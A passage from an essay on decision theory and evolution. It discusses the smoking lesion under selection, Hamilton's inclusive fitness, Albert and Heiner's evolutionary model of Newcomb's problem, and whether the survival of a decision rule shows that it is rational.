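At first the refraining rule spreads quickly, because most of its followers are healthy. Once the carriers have nearly died out, almost everyone is healthy whichever rule they follow, and the only remaining difference between the groups is the pleasure of smoking. The smoking rule then recovers, and after 29 generations more than half the population follows it again. Someone who looked only at the first six generations would conclude that refraining was the better rule.

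### What travels with a rule

A rule can therefore succeed in a population because of what it is correlated with, as well as what it does. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also succeeds because of a correlation, since a cooperator would gain 1 by defecting against the same partner. But cooperation is correlated with cooperation by the rule's other followers, so if everyone adopts the rule, they benefit each other and get 2 each instead of 0. Refraining, however, doesn't cause healthy genes, so they wouldn't become more common if everyone refrained.

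We can't tell which of these is happening just from a strategy's growth. Even biologists who agree on the numbers can describe the causes differently. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* contrasts two mathematically equivalent ways of modelling altruism. The direct fitness approach counts what an altruist receives from others, while Hamilton's inclusive fitness approach counts what she gives them, weighted by how closely they are related to her. The paper argues that only Hamilton's approach separates the causes unambiguously, and compares its structure to CDT's.

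Skyrms explains that the totals agree because, on average, the extra help cooperators get from each other must equal the extra help they give each other, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the result. A causal theorist can therefore explain how cooperation spreads in terms of what cooperators do for each other, without accepting that an individual should choose the act with the highest conditional expected payoff.

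### Newcomb's problem with observable types

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, apply selection to the way people reason. Their model randomly matches predictors with people whose choices they try to predict. The predictor can observe which of two types a person is. Backtrackers account for their own predictability when they calculate expected utility, so they take one box. The others treat the prediction as disconnected from their choice and take both boxes.

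The approach is indirect because selection acts on a way of making decisions, which then determines what people do, rather than on one-boxing as a fixed habit. Economists have used the same method to study preferences. Under this approach, selection may favour people whose aims differ from their own reproductive success, as DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton explain in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*.

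Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours backtrackers when people are predictable. They use a causal analysis to show that this result doesn't depend on strange assumptions about causation. A person has her type before the predictor sees it, so her type can influence both the prediction and her choice without backward causation.

With the usual prizes, backtrackers spread only if their chance of finding the million is more than 0.001 higher than the others'. Sjölander's policy-maker faced the same threshold.

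The advantage also lasts only if the sign of a person's type is hard to fake. A few two-boxers who looked exactly like backtrackers to the predictor would find the million as often as backtrackers do and also take the extra $1,000, so they would spread among the backtrackers unless predictors found a better sign.

### Whether survival is evidence of rationality

Someone who defends taking both boxes can accept all these results and still deny that they bear on rationality. Selection explains which rules survive, while a theory of rational choice is supposed to evaluate a person's decision by her own aims and evidence. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms discusses how evolution sometimes supports rational choice and sometimes doesn't.

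*Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) partly supports the objection. It simulated agents playing the prisoner's dilemma on a network where each had three neighbours. The agents evolved false representations of their situation, which helped them cooperate and kept social welfare higher. If survival proved rationality, it would be rational for these agents to believe things that aren't true.

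Topper replies that since EDT, CDT and FDT are all attempts to maximise expected utility, we should use whichever does this most effectively, without first settling which makes the most metaphysical sense. This reply is more convincing if payoffs measure what people care about rather than how many children they have. We can also follow Greene in requiring everyone in the contest to have accurate beliefs, which would exclude the deluded cooperators.

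But the single-gene version of the smoking lesion meets both conditions, since the payoffs are people's own utilities and the refrainers' figures are accurate. The refrainers' rule still spreads, although every one of them would be better off smoking. A pragmatist therefore has to ask what difference a rule makes to the people who adopt it, not just how well its current followers do. Refraining fails by this standard because someone who switches to it keeps the genes she already had.

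Backtracking does better because someone who becomes a backtracker before the predictor observes her type will probably find the million. Carl, the CDT follower who would gladly change his rule on Monday, already accepts this. He can also accept every figure in Albert and Heiner's model and still say that a backtracker facing a full box gains nothing by giving up $1,000.
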